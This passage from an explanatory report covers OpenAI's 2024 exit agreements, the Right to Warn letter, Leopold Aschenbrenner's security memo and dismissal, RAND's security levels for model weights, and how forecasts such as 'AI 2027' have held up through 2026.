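The secrecy made it hard for outsiders to learn anything from former employees. They might refrain from criticising OpenAI because they thought well of it or because they had signed the agreement, so their silence was no evidence either way. LaMDA's statement that it was sentient had been useless for much the same reason. The post about canaries proposed a partial remedy: listing people who had said openly that the terms did not bind them. It found seven, including Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic. Readers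 can infer more from a missing name as such a list grows.

Companies often ask departing staff not to criticise them, usually in return for extra money. A specialist in employment contracts told Mowshowitz that most of OpenAI's terms were close to normal practice but the seven-day deadline was not. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take away equity people had already earned was "egregious and unusual".

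Other pressures besides the agreement also kept people quiet. Beth Barnes signed it when she left OpenAI, and her work at the evaluation group METR depends on dealing with AI companies. She said fear of losing money had never influenced her, and she thought confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power did more to discourage criticism. For example, a company could stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends on its staff.

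### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Kokotajlo did not sign the exit agreement. In comments on *simeon_c's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, he estimated that the equity he had given up was worth at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

By refusing, he kept the right to say that he distrusted OpenAI and to explain why. He still could not reveal anything confidential, because when he joined he had promised to keep the company's secrets.

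Kokotajlo was not sure that refusing to sign was worth the money. He wrote that he did not yet know what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". One commenter asked whether he could have done more good by signing, keeping the money and giving it away. Another replied that nobody bound by a secret agreement not to criticise a major AI company should lead an AI safety organisation or work on policy, and that Kokotajlo had a good chance of doing one or the other. The second argument is better, because people listen to a former insider on the assumption that he would tell them if something were wrong, and they would have had no reason to assume that of Kokotajlo if he had signed.

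He might have kept both the equity and his freedom by fighting the agreement in court. Barnes later received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable. But a lawsuit against a company worth about $80 billion would have been expensive, and he could not count on winning.

Refusing also left him free to admit that the agreement existed, because he had not promised to keep it secret. He does not seem to have planned this benefit. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Fallout* (2024) states that everyone before him had signed and could not talk about it. His comments about the money spread widely on Twitter, and Piper's first report followed.

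His choice was reasonable even before any of that happened. He believed that OpenAI might mishandle an extremely dangerous technology, and very few people who knew the company from the inside were free to criticise it. The cost fell mainly on his own family, and he and his wife had agreed to it. Someone with smaller savings or more dependants could reasonably have signed the exit agreement, even if they shared his judgment of OpenAI.

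### Altman's apology and the documents

The day after Piper's first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. He said he had not known about the provision but should have, and that few things had embarrassed him as much while running the company.

Piper then published documents that made this hard to believe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release or lose the equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that banned criticism. All three signatures on the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, dated April 10, 2023, were Altman's. The papers allowed that company to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to choose who could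 take part in tender offers.

Altman's signature shows that he approved the papers, but chief executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. Mowshowitz argues that lawyers would not slip in terms this unusual without telling the executives. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge. His claim that he did not know about them remains untested because the evidence that would settle it is in OpenAI's internal messages.

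Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Mowshowitz points to exit papers from April 29, 2024, less than three weeks before Piper's first report, that contain the same kind of terms. OpenAI seems to have kept using the terms after it knew about the problem, or at least until very shortly before then.

According to CNBC (2024), OpenAI wrote to former employees on May 23 that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard agreement and to release people who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes Kwon's apology for the distress the company had caused.

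It was a substantial reversal, and it took less than a week. About half a dozen former employees whom Piper already knew told her that OpenAI had released them. The promise still had gaps:

- Some of the letters said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and a company can change its intentions.
- The exception for mutual agreements covered some of the most senior people, including Sutskever, who probably knew the most.
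- Former employees still depended on OpenAI to sell their equity. It told Vox that they had always been able to sell at the same price as others and that it did not expect this to change. In at least two earlier sales, however, it had let them sell only $2 million worth, against $10 million for current staff.

OpenAI released Jeremy Schlatter, a former employee, from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning the agreement. He had to write back and ask for permission to say that he had been released.

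Kokotajlo kept his equity. A LessWrong commenter wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to give it back, but OpenAI maintained that it had never taken anyone's equity. The accounts may differ because Kokotajlo resigned in April and had 60 days to sign the exit agreement, so his deadline had not passed when OpenAI changed its policy.

OpenAI's own documents and its apology confirm the central claim about the agreement, that the company used people's earned pay to stop them criticising it. This claim has the strongest evidence of any about conduct in this episode, because outsiders could read the contract themselves. The evidence is less complete for the complaint about computing power and for the board's complaint about Altman.

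### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

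The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories broke no law. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism of its handling of risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with people's vested equity or other earned benefits.
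2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let employees raise such concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try that first.

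The letter does not accuse any company of a specific dangerous act. Platformer raised the question in the title of its article, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Confidentiality agreements may explain part of the vagueness, since a detailed accusation could have revealed protected information. But Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust, and he wanted to show that the demand was not only about OpenAI.

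An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but she neither accepted nor rejected the principles. Google declined to comment. OpenAI had already partly met the first principle by dropping its ban on criticism. Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for employees to report breaches of its safety policy, but the second principle also required a route to regulators and outside experts.

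VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported that OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter, and that it included many of the company's existing directors. Directors are not an independent outside body. The committee has since gained importance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, wrote that the committee supposedly has the power to halt a model's release. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 would test whether the committee used that power.

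People who agreed about the danger disagreed about the fourth principle. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, called it "obviously crazy" because it would let safety staff reveal confidential information whenever they judged it right. He pointed out that people at the leading AI companies had long discussed the risk of catastrophe in public, with their bosses' support, on the understanding that they kept company secrets. He expected product teams that feared leaks to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings.

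Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that colleagues asked for her view on launches even though she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience addresses part of Achiam's worry. Colleagues can forgive somebody for objecting to a launch in a meeting, but perhaps not for publishing what was said there.

Achiam also read the principle more broadly than its wording supports. The principle protects public disclosure only after other processes have failed, and the signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company could therefore make public disclosures rarer by building a channel that employees trusted. But the letter does not specify who decides whether a process has failed. Employees would have little protection if the company decided, while Achiam's objection would largely stand if they decided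 for themselves. A regulator able to receive secrets in confidence could decide instead, but in June 2024 no American regulator had that role for the risks that concerned the signatories.

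## 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo and his dismissal from OpenAI

In April 2024, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team. He had told the board that the company could not stop foreign governments from stealing its technology. Two months later, the Right to Warn letter called on companies to protect this kind of appeal to the board.

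Most of what outsiders know about the dismissal comes from Aschenbrenner, who described it in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Patel introduced him as a friend, and the interview also promoted Aschenbrenner's new essay series, "Situational Awareness", and an investment firm he was starting. His account may be accurate, but the friendship and the promotion are reasons to check which parts others have confirmed.

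### From the memo to the dismissal

Aschenbrenner says he wrote an internal memo in 2023 about OpenAI's security. He told Patel he had thought the security was "egregiously insufficient" to keep foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. Nobody has published the memo, so he may have used milder words in it. He says he showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful.

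A few weeks later, he says, a major security incident prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. Independent reporting confirms that the memo reached the board. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that he argued OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

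The Times linked the memo to an intrusion in early 2023, when a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. Executives told employees about the breach in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

This may not be the incident Aschenbrenner meant. Patel said that the superalignment team had just started when Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI, and the company announced the team in July 2023. If he joined that summer, he could not have written a memo a few weeks before this intrusion, which staff had heard about in April. But he might have joined some months before the announcement. According to a footnote to the interview transcript, an item once linked there was not the incident he meant. The footnote does not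 identify the right one.

Aschenbrenner is the only source for what happened next. He says the directors pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, and that within days the leaders made clear they were unhappy with him. The personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. Someone there told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

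OpenAI had to be careful about discrimination, since American law forbids it from refusing to hire people because of their nationality. But a company can defend itself against a government's spies without excluding anyone on that basis. Unless the memo singled out employees by origin, the reply Aschenbrenner describes was a poor answer to it.

In November 2023 he declined to sign the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. He says he thought the board should probably resign, but objected that the letter didn't ask for an independent board to replace it. He also says OpenAI promoted him a few months before dismissing him, which makes it less likely that the company had wanted him out since the memo.

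In Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal, a company lawyer first called him in for a talk that soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked about his views on AGI and how much security it needed, whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done while the board was removing Altman. OpenAI then questioned a couple of his colleagues, searched his digital records and dismissed him.

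The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, was the first to report that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It said it was unclear what they had leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* guessed that the leak concerned Q*, a secret project on reasoning. That guess does not fit the document that, by Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI later identified.

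### Two explanations for the dismissal

Aschenbrenner says that he and others pressed OpenAI to specify the leak, and that it named a planning document from 2023. He had written down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and sent them to three outside researchers for comment. Before sending them, he checked the text for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document also linked to internal slides that outsiders could not open.

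| Point in dispute | OpenAI's position | Aschenbrenner's position |
|---|---|---|
| The planning document | It was confidential because of a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 | The timescale was already public, and colleagues often asked outsiders for comments |
| The investigation | He was not forthcoming about who had received the document | He had forgotten, because he had spent one day on it more than six months before |
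| Talks with outsiders about policy | He discussed government control of AGI in a way the company disliked | Such conversations were normal at OpenAI |
| The security memo | His concerns "did not lead to his separation" | OpenAI told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him |

Only the statement about the security memo comes directly from OpenAI. Spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois gave it to the Times in July 2024 and added that the company disagreed with many of Aschenbrenner's later claims about its work. The other OpenAI entries are what Aschenbrenner says the company told him. In June, OpenAI had not responded to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

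If the document was as he describes it, the accusation of leaking looks weak, because the superalignment team had publicly given itself four years from July 2023 to solve alignment. But that deadline is not quite the same as an expected date for AGI, so the three researchers may have learned something new from the line.

The two explanations may also be compatible. Many employers warn someone for a first offence and dismiss them for a second. If OpenAI treated the memo as the first offence and the planning document as the second, it could truthfully say that it dismissed him for a leak, and he could still be right that he would have kept his job without the memo. Bourgeois spoke only of the concerns he had raised, not of his taking them to the board. But if OpenAI did count the memo as an offence, it still punished him for informing the directors who were supposed to oversee it.

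Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- the written warning, which should state what he had done wrong
- notes from the dismissal meeting, or the testimony of someone who was there
- the internal and external versions of the planning document
- records of how OpenAI treated other employees who sent drafts to outsiders

The most revealing evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar drafts. If it allowed them to do so and punished only a critic, the leak was probably a pretext for firing him. Aschenbrenner says a few dozen former colleagues found the dismissal "insane", but they may have heard only his side.

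None of these records has become public, so Aschenbrenner's claim about the reason for his dismissal remains untested. Helen Toner's testimony about Altman's "resistance of board oversight" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) makes it more plausible that OpenAI's leaders resented the memo, but it does not show why they dismissed him.

Aschenbrenner raised his concern with colleagues and managers first, and took it to the board only after an incident had made it more urgent. Patel suggested that a defender of OpenAI might accuse Aschenbrenner of going outside the chain of command. That complaint would be fair in an ordinary disagreement, but the directors needed information to do their duty of putting safety first. He admits that he could have been more diplomatic.

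OpenAI also offered him equity worth nearly $1 million if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused. Unlike Kokotajlo, he had not yet earned the equity, because he left just before his first portion was due to vest. So OpenAI was offering him something extra for his signature, as companies often do.

### What a thief would gain, and how to stop one

Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights gets the finished model. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, drew on interviews with 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its report on how to protect such files. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). For the same amount, a thief could have had the stolen model write roughly 12 trillion words, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

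In 2024 many people doubted that the theft of a model's weights would do much harm. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had the company's latest model. Aschenbrenner agreed that the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little. But in his essay on security in Situational Awareness, he argued that companies would need years to build adequate defences and so had to start before their models became dangerous.

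In the short term, he was more worried about research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of improvements could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. Such secrets are also harder to guard than model weights, because an employee can give away a method in a short conversation, while a weights file can take up terabytes.

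RAND's researchers defined five security levels for weights, according to the attackers that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy |
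| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, he would get through two layers once in 100 attempts and four once in 10,000. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, and a bribed administrator might be able to open several at once. An attacker who found a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine could bypass all of them.

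Because weights files are so large, a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. At one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes would take a thief 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. Some of the experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would hinder legitimate work.

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. People were still working out the requirements in May 2026, when the first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared. In a talk, *Security*, a co-leader of a cross-industry task force said the group hoped to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years.

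Aschenbrenner was therefore right that OpenAI could not withstand an attack by a determined state, but no other AI company could have either. To justify calling its security "egregiously" insufficient, he needed to show that it fell well short of what a company could reasonably have done in 2023.

### Evidence of weak security

The 2023 intrusion partly supports him. OpenAI's executives thought the hacker had acted alone and knew of no link between him and any foreign state. If one person could read researchers' discussions of their latest technology, a state agency could presumably have done the same. But the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the intrusion is better evidence that research secrets were vulnerable than that model weights were.

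OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner complained that leaders called security their top priority but put other things first when security required trade-offs. Outsiders would need to see budgets and internal decisions from 2023 to know who was right.

OpenAI later adopted much stricter security measures. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had limited which employees could learn about sensitive projects, moved some technology to offline computers, and installed fingerprint scanners in parts of its offices. The company also blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

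OpenAI's technology had become more valuable over the previous two years, so these measures show that its security could be improved, but not that it had been indefensible two years earlier. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. DeepSeek could have done that through ordinary use of OpenAI's products, without breaching its security.

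Two incidents in October 2026 show that frontier companies still had weak points. In one, on October 9, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. A hidden microphone is better suited to stealing research secrets than terabytes of data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise sharing each secret with as few people as possible, which would limit what such a device could pick up, though executives discuss many secrets in the same meetings.

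The same month, researchers at a security startup called Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. In eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it exposed no weights, source code or conversations and that Cathedral was overstating the risk.

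If Anthropic is right, it had kept its weights separate from its office systems, as RAND recommends. But this incident did not fully test that separation, since a state's hackers could spend months looking for a way past it. The incident also resembles the 2023 OpenAI intrusion, in which the attacker reached only staff messages but still obtained technical details.

The evidence partly supports Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI's security was inadequate. There is good evidence that research secrets were poorly protected but much weaker evidence that model weights were, and no public evidence establishes how OpenAI's security compared with its competitors' in 2023.

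### Evidence of theft by a state

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was downloading all American AI companies' research and code every night. Neither man produced evidence of such a theft at OpenAI, and weak security does not show that a state was stealing anything.

In the clearest public case, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not notice at the time. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage, which under American law means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The case shows that one employee could get valuable AI secrets out of a company with far more security experience than OpenAI, though it is not evidence that Chinese intelligence directed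 him or that anyone did the same at OpenAI.

The lack of a known theft at OpenAI is only weak evidence that none took place. RAND's researchers note that the most capable hackers usually go undetected for years, and national security experts told them that the great majority of major state attacks never become public. If outsiders would hear of a successful theft within two years only one time in five, someone who began by thinking a theft as likely as not should still put the chance at about 44 percent after two years without news of one. Whether a state has stolen OpenAI's secrets remains unsettled, and the company itself may not know.

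## 2024–2026: How the forecasts of Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner have fared

Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who both left OpenAI in April 2024, have each published predictions of how AI would develop and when. Readers can check these predictions in a way they cannot check Hinton's 10 percent estimate. The predictions are in three texts: Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 looks like" (2021), Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (June 2024), and "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025.

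### Writing the future one year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He began with an imagined history of 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023 as the next step, and continued this way to 2026. This meant he had to decide, for each year, what companies would do with the technology they had just built, which a forecaster can ignore when only putting a probability on "human-level AI by 2040".

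Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the results with him. Six of his predictions are specific enough to score:

| Prediction | Year given | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue covers the cost of training within about a year | 2023 | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion | Borne out |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | The shortage got worse and the factories were late | Refuted |
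| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI | Partly borne out |
| Developers care less about size and more about running models for longer, in teams | 2025 | Reasoning models and AI agents became the main line of work | Borne out |
| AI assistants do serious paid work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | 2026 | They do, and the number of users is higher | Borne out |
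| Propaganda and censorship by AI split the internet into rival territories | 2026 | No such split | Refuted |

A story this detailed is bound to contain errors. If an author makes 20 independent predictions, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true, about 16 should come true, but the chance that all 20 do is only about 1 percent. It is therefore fairer to judge Kokotajlo by the share of his predictions that came true, which is high. He foresaw the move from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then to agents, and he got the years roughly right.

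In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote of the essay that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions, such as American limits on chip exports to China, which came in 2022 and not in 2024 as forecast. Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", so he is not a neutral judge. People also reread old forecasts mainly when they turned out well, and nobody has counted the equally detailed stories from 2021 that turned out wrong. Kokotajlo had already asked critics to produce a more accurate story of their own from 2021. That is a fair way to test whether he did better than others, but it does not show how much of his success was luck. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

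### Counting tenfold increases

Aschenbrenner relied on arithmetic instead of a story. In the opening chapter of "Situational Awareness", *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he counts orders of magnitude, each of which is a tenfold increase. His projection from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to the end of 2027 goes roughly like this:

1. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. Four years of that makes two orders of magnitude, or 100 times.
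2. Better algorithms had been reducing the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate, which is worth another 100 times.
3. Multiplied together, these give 10,000 times as much "effective compute".
4. Developers also make models more usable, for example by letting them use tools or reason in steps. Aschenbrenner calls this "unhobbling". He left it out of the multiplication but expected it to turn chatbots into something like remote workers.
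5. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4, raw computing power had grown 3,000 to 10,000 times, and algorithms had added another 10 to 100 times. In his analogy, this took the models from preschooler to smart high-school student. A second jump of that size could produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job.

Aschenbrenner's headline figure for the second jump was 100,000 times, ten times what his own yearly rates produce. Reaching it would require something more, such as a training cluster costing over $100 billion, which he called plausible but less likely than one costing tens of billions. His last step, from the multiplication to a level of ability, is also much less rigorous than the multiplication itself, because nobody has a scale on which the distance from preschooler to high-school student equals the distance from high-school student to working researcher.

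Aschenbrenner's (2024) forecast of AI spending in 2026 has held up well, and his forecast of the largest training cluster's size was at least close. He expected total AI investment of about $500 billion that year, and a largest cluster that would cost tens of billions of dollars and draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend about $650 billion that year, much of it on AI. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that his company's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee had reached a gigawatt, although outside analysts doubted that it yet had the cooling to use that much.

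Aschenbrenner predicted that AI models would master GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two. At the time, the best model scored about 60 percent and specialists scored about 80 percent. OpenAI's o3 exceeded the specialists' score in December 2024.

He also took seriously the objection that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and guessed that they would find a way round it. They did, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. The claim that AI will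 be able to do a researcher's job by 2027 is therefore untested, and the remaining parts of the job are the hardest for a computer to check.

His political forecasts have done worse. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions: three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was his expectation that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. Much of his argument about China assumed that the best American methods would stay secret unless stolen, and strong open models weaken that assumption. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he also expected the US government to nationalise AGI research. It had not done so by December 2026, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public.

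Aschenbrenner also launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. If he is badly wrong about AI, he and his clients should lose money, which gives him a reason to be careful that most commentators lack. But he also profits when other people adopt his views and buy the same stocks. The fund's returns are a poor test of the essay because AI companies' stocks could rise for years without anyone building AGI.

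### "AI 2027" and its authors' own marks

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) again wrote one period at a time, this time with help from trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback. They discarded their first complete draft and started again. In the scenario, which has two endings, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. They called 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were later. Many readers missed that distinction, and a note added in November 2025 explains it.

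They marked their predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), named after the group Kokotajlo founded.

| Measure in 2025 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
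| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, places its 2027 events 21 to 33 months after publication. At the slower pace, those events would come about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they also expected growth in computing power to slow, they estimated a later period, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

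The authors graded their own forecasts, which can invite leniency, but they published the numbers and criticised their own work. They admitted that a graph they had shared contained an error. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted in that graph, and 1.04 times the pace in a correct version. Other forecasters also made mistakes. Respondents to the survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, when the real figure was 81, and guessed only about half of the leading companies' combined revenue.

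The scenario puts the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion at the end of 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

### How long a task AI can finish

The forecasters lean heavily on a measure devised at the evaluation group METR. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. The researchers fit a curve to this decline, which can be written as:

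P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, so its "80 percent horizon" is one hour. A horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes, which may be minutes. In that paper the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and stood at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

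Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months and public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. That is very fast, but still behind "AI 2027". A central version of the scenario's timelines model projected an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's 27-hour figure is a 50 percent horizon, which is a lower bar, and even that would take another eight months to reach 120 hours at the current rate. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks and companies have stronger unreleased models.

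A steady line on METR's graph may not mean steady progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement could therefore take a model across that whole range, which made going from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's models are far beyond that range, so this effect can't explain their recent doublings.

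More importantly, METR's clean, checkable tasks are unlike most research. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the task lengths in the original "AI 2027" scenario were more than 110 times either company's figure. The two kinds of task differ too much to convert this ratio into a delay in years, but the in-house figures better reflect the messy work that automating research requires.

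### The forecast of November 2026

Kokotajlo and his "AI 2027" co-authors lengthened their timelines during 2025. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance that an "automated coder" would exist by late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his estimate up to mid-2028, and an update in August changed it only slightly.

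METR then published a study of Anthropic. According to an account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining points on an internal index of test scores about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

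Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a speed-up of 1.7 put reality five months ahead of "AI 2027". The 1.7 is for overall progress, while the scenario's higher figure, 1.9 by the end of 2026, is for the productivity of software research alone. Progress comes from better software and more computing power, and AI researchers mostly speed up the software. If each contributes half, as in Aschenbrenner's sums, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast.

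All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this roughly as the point when a company would choose AI alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given only a 50 percent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

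Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, but a revision this large counts against the earlier forecast. Three months before, their model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4 percent. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model was much too confident.

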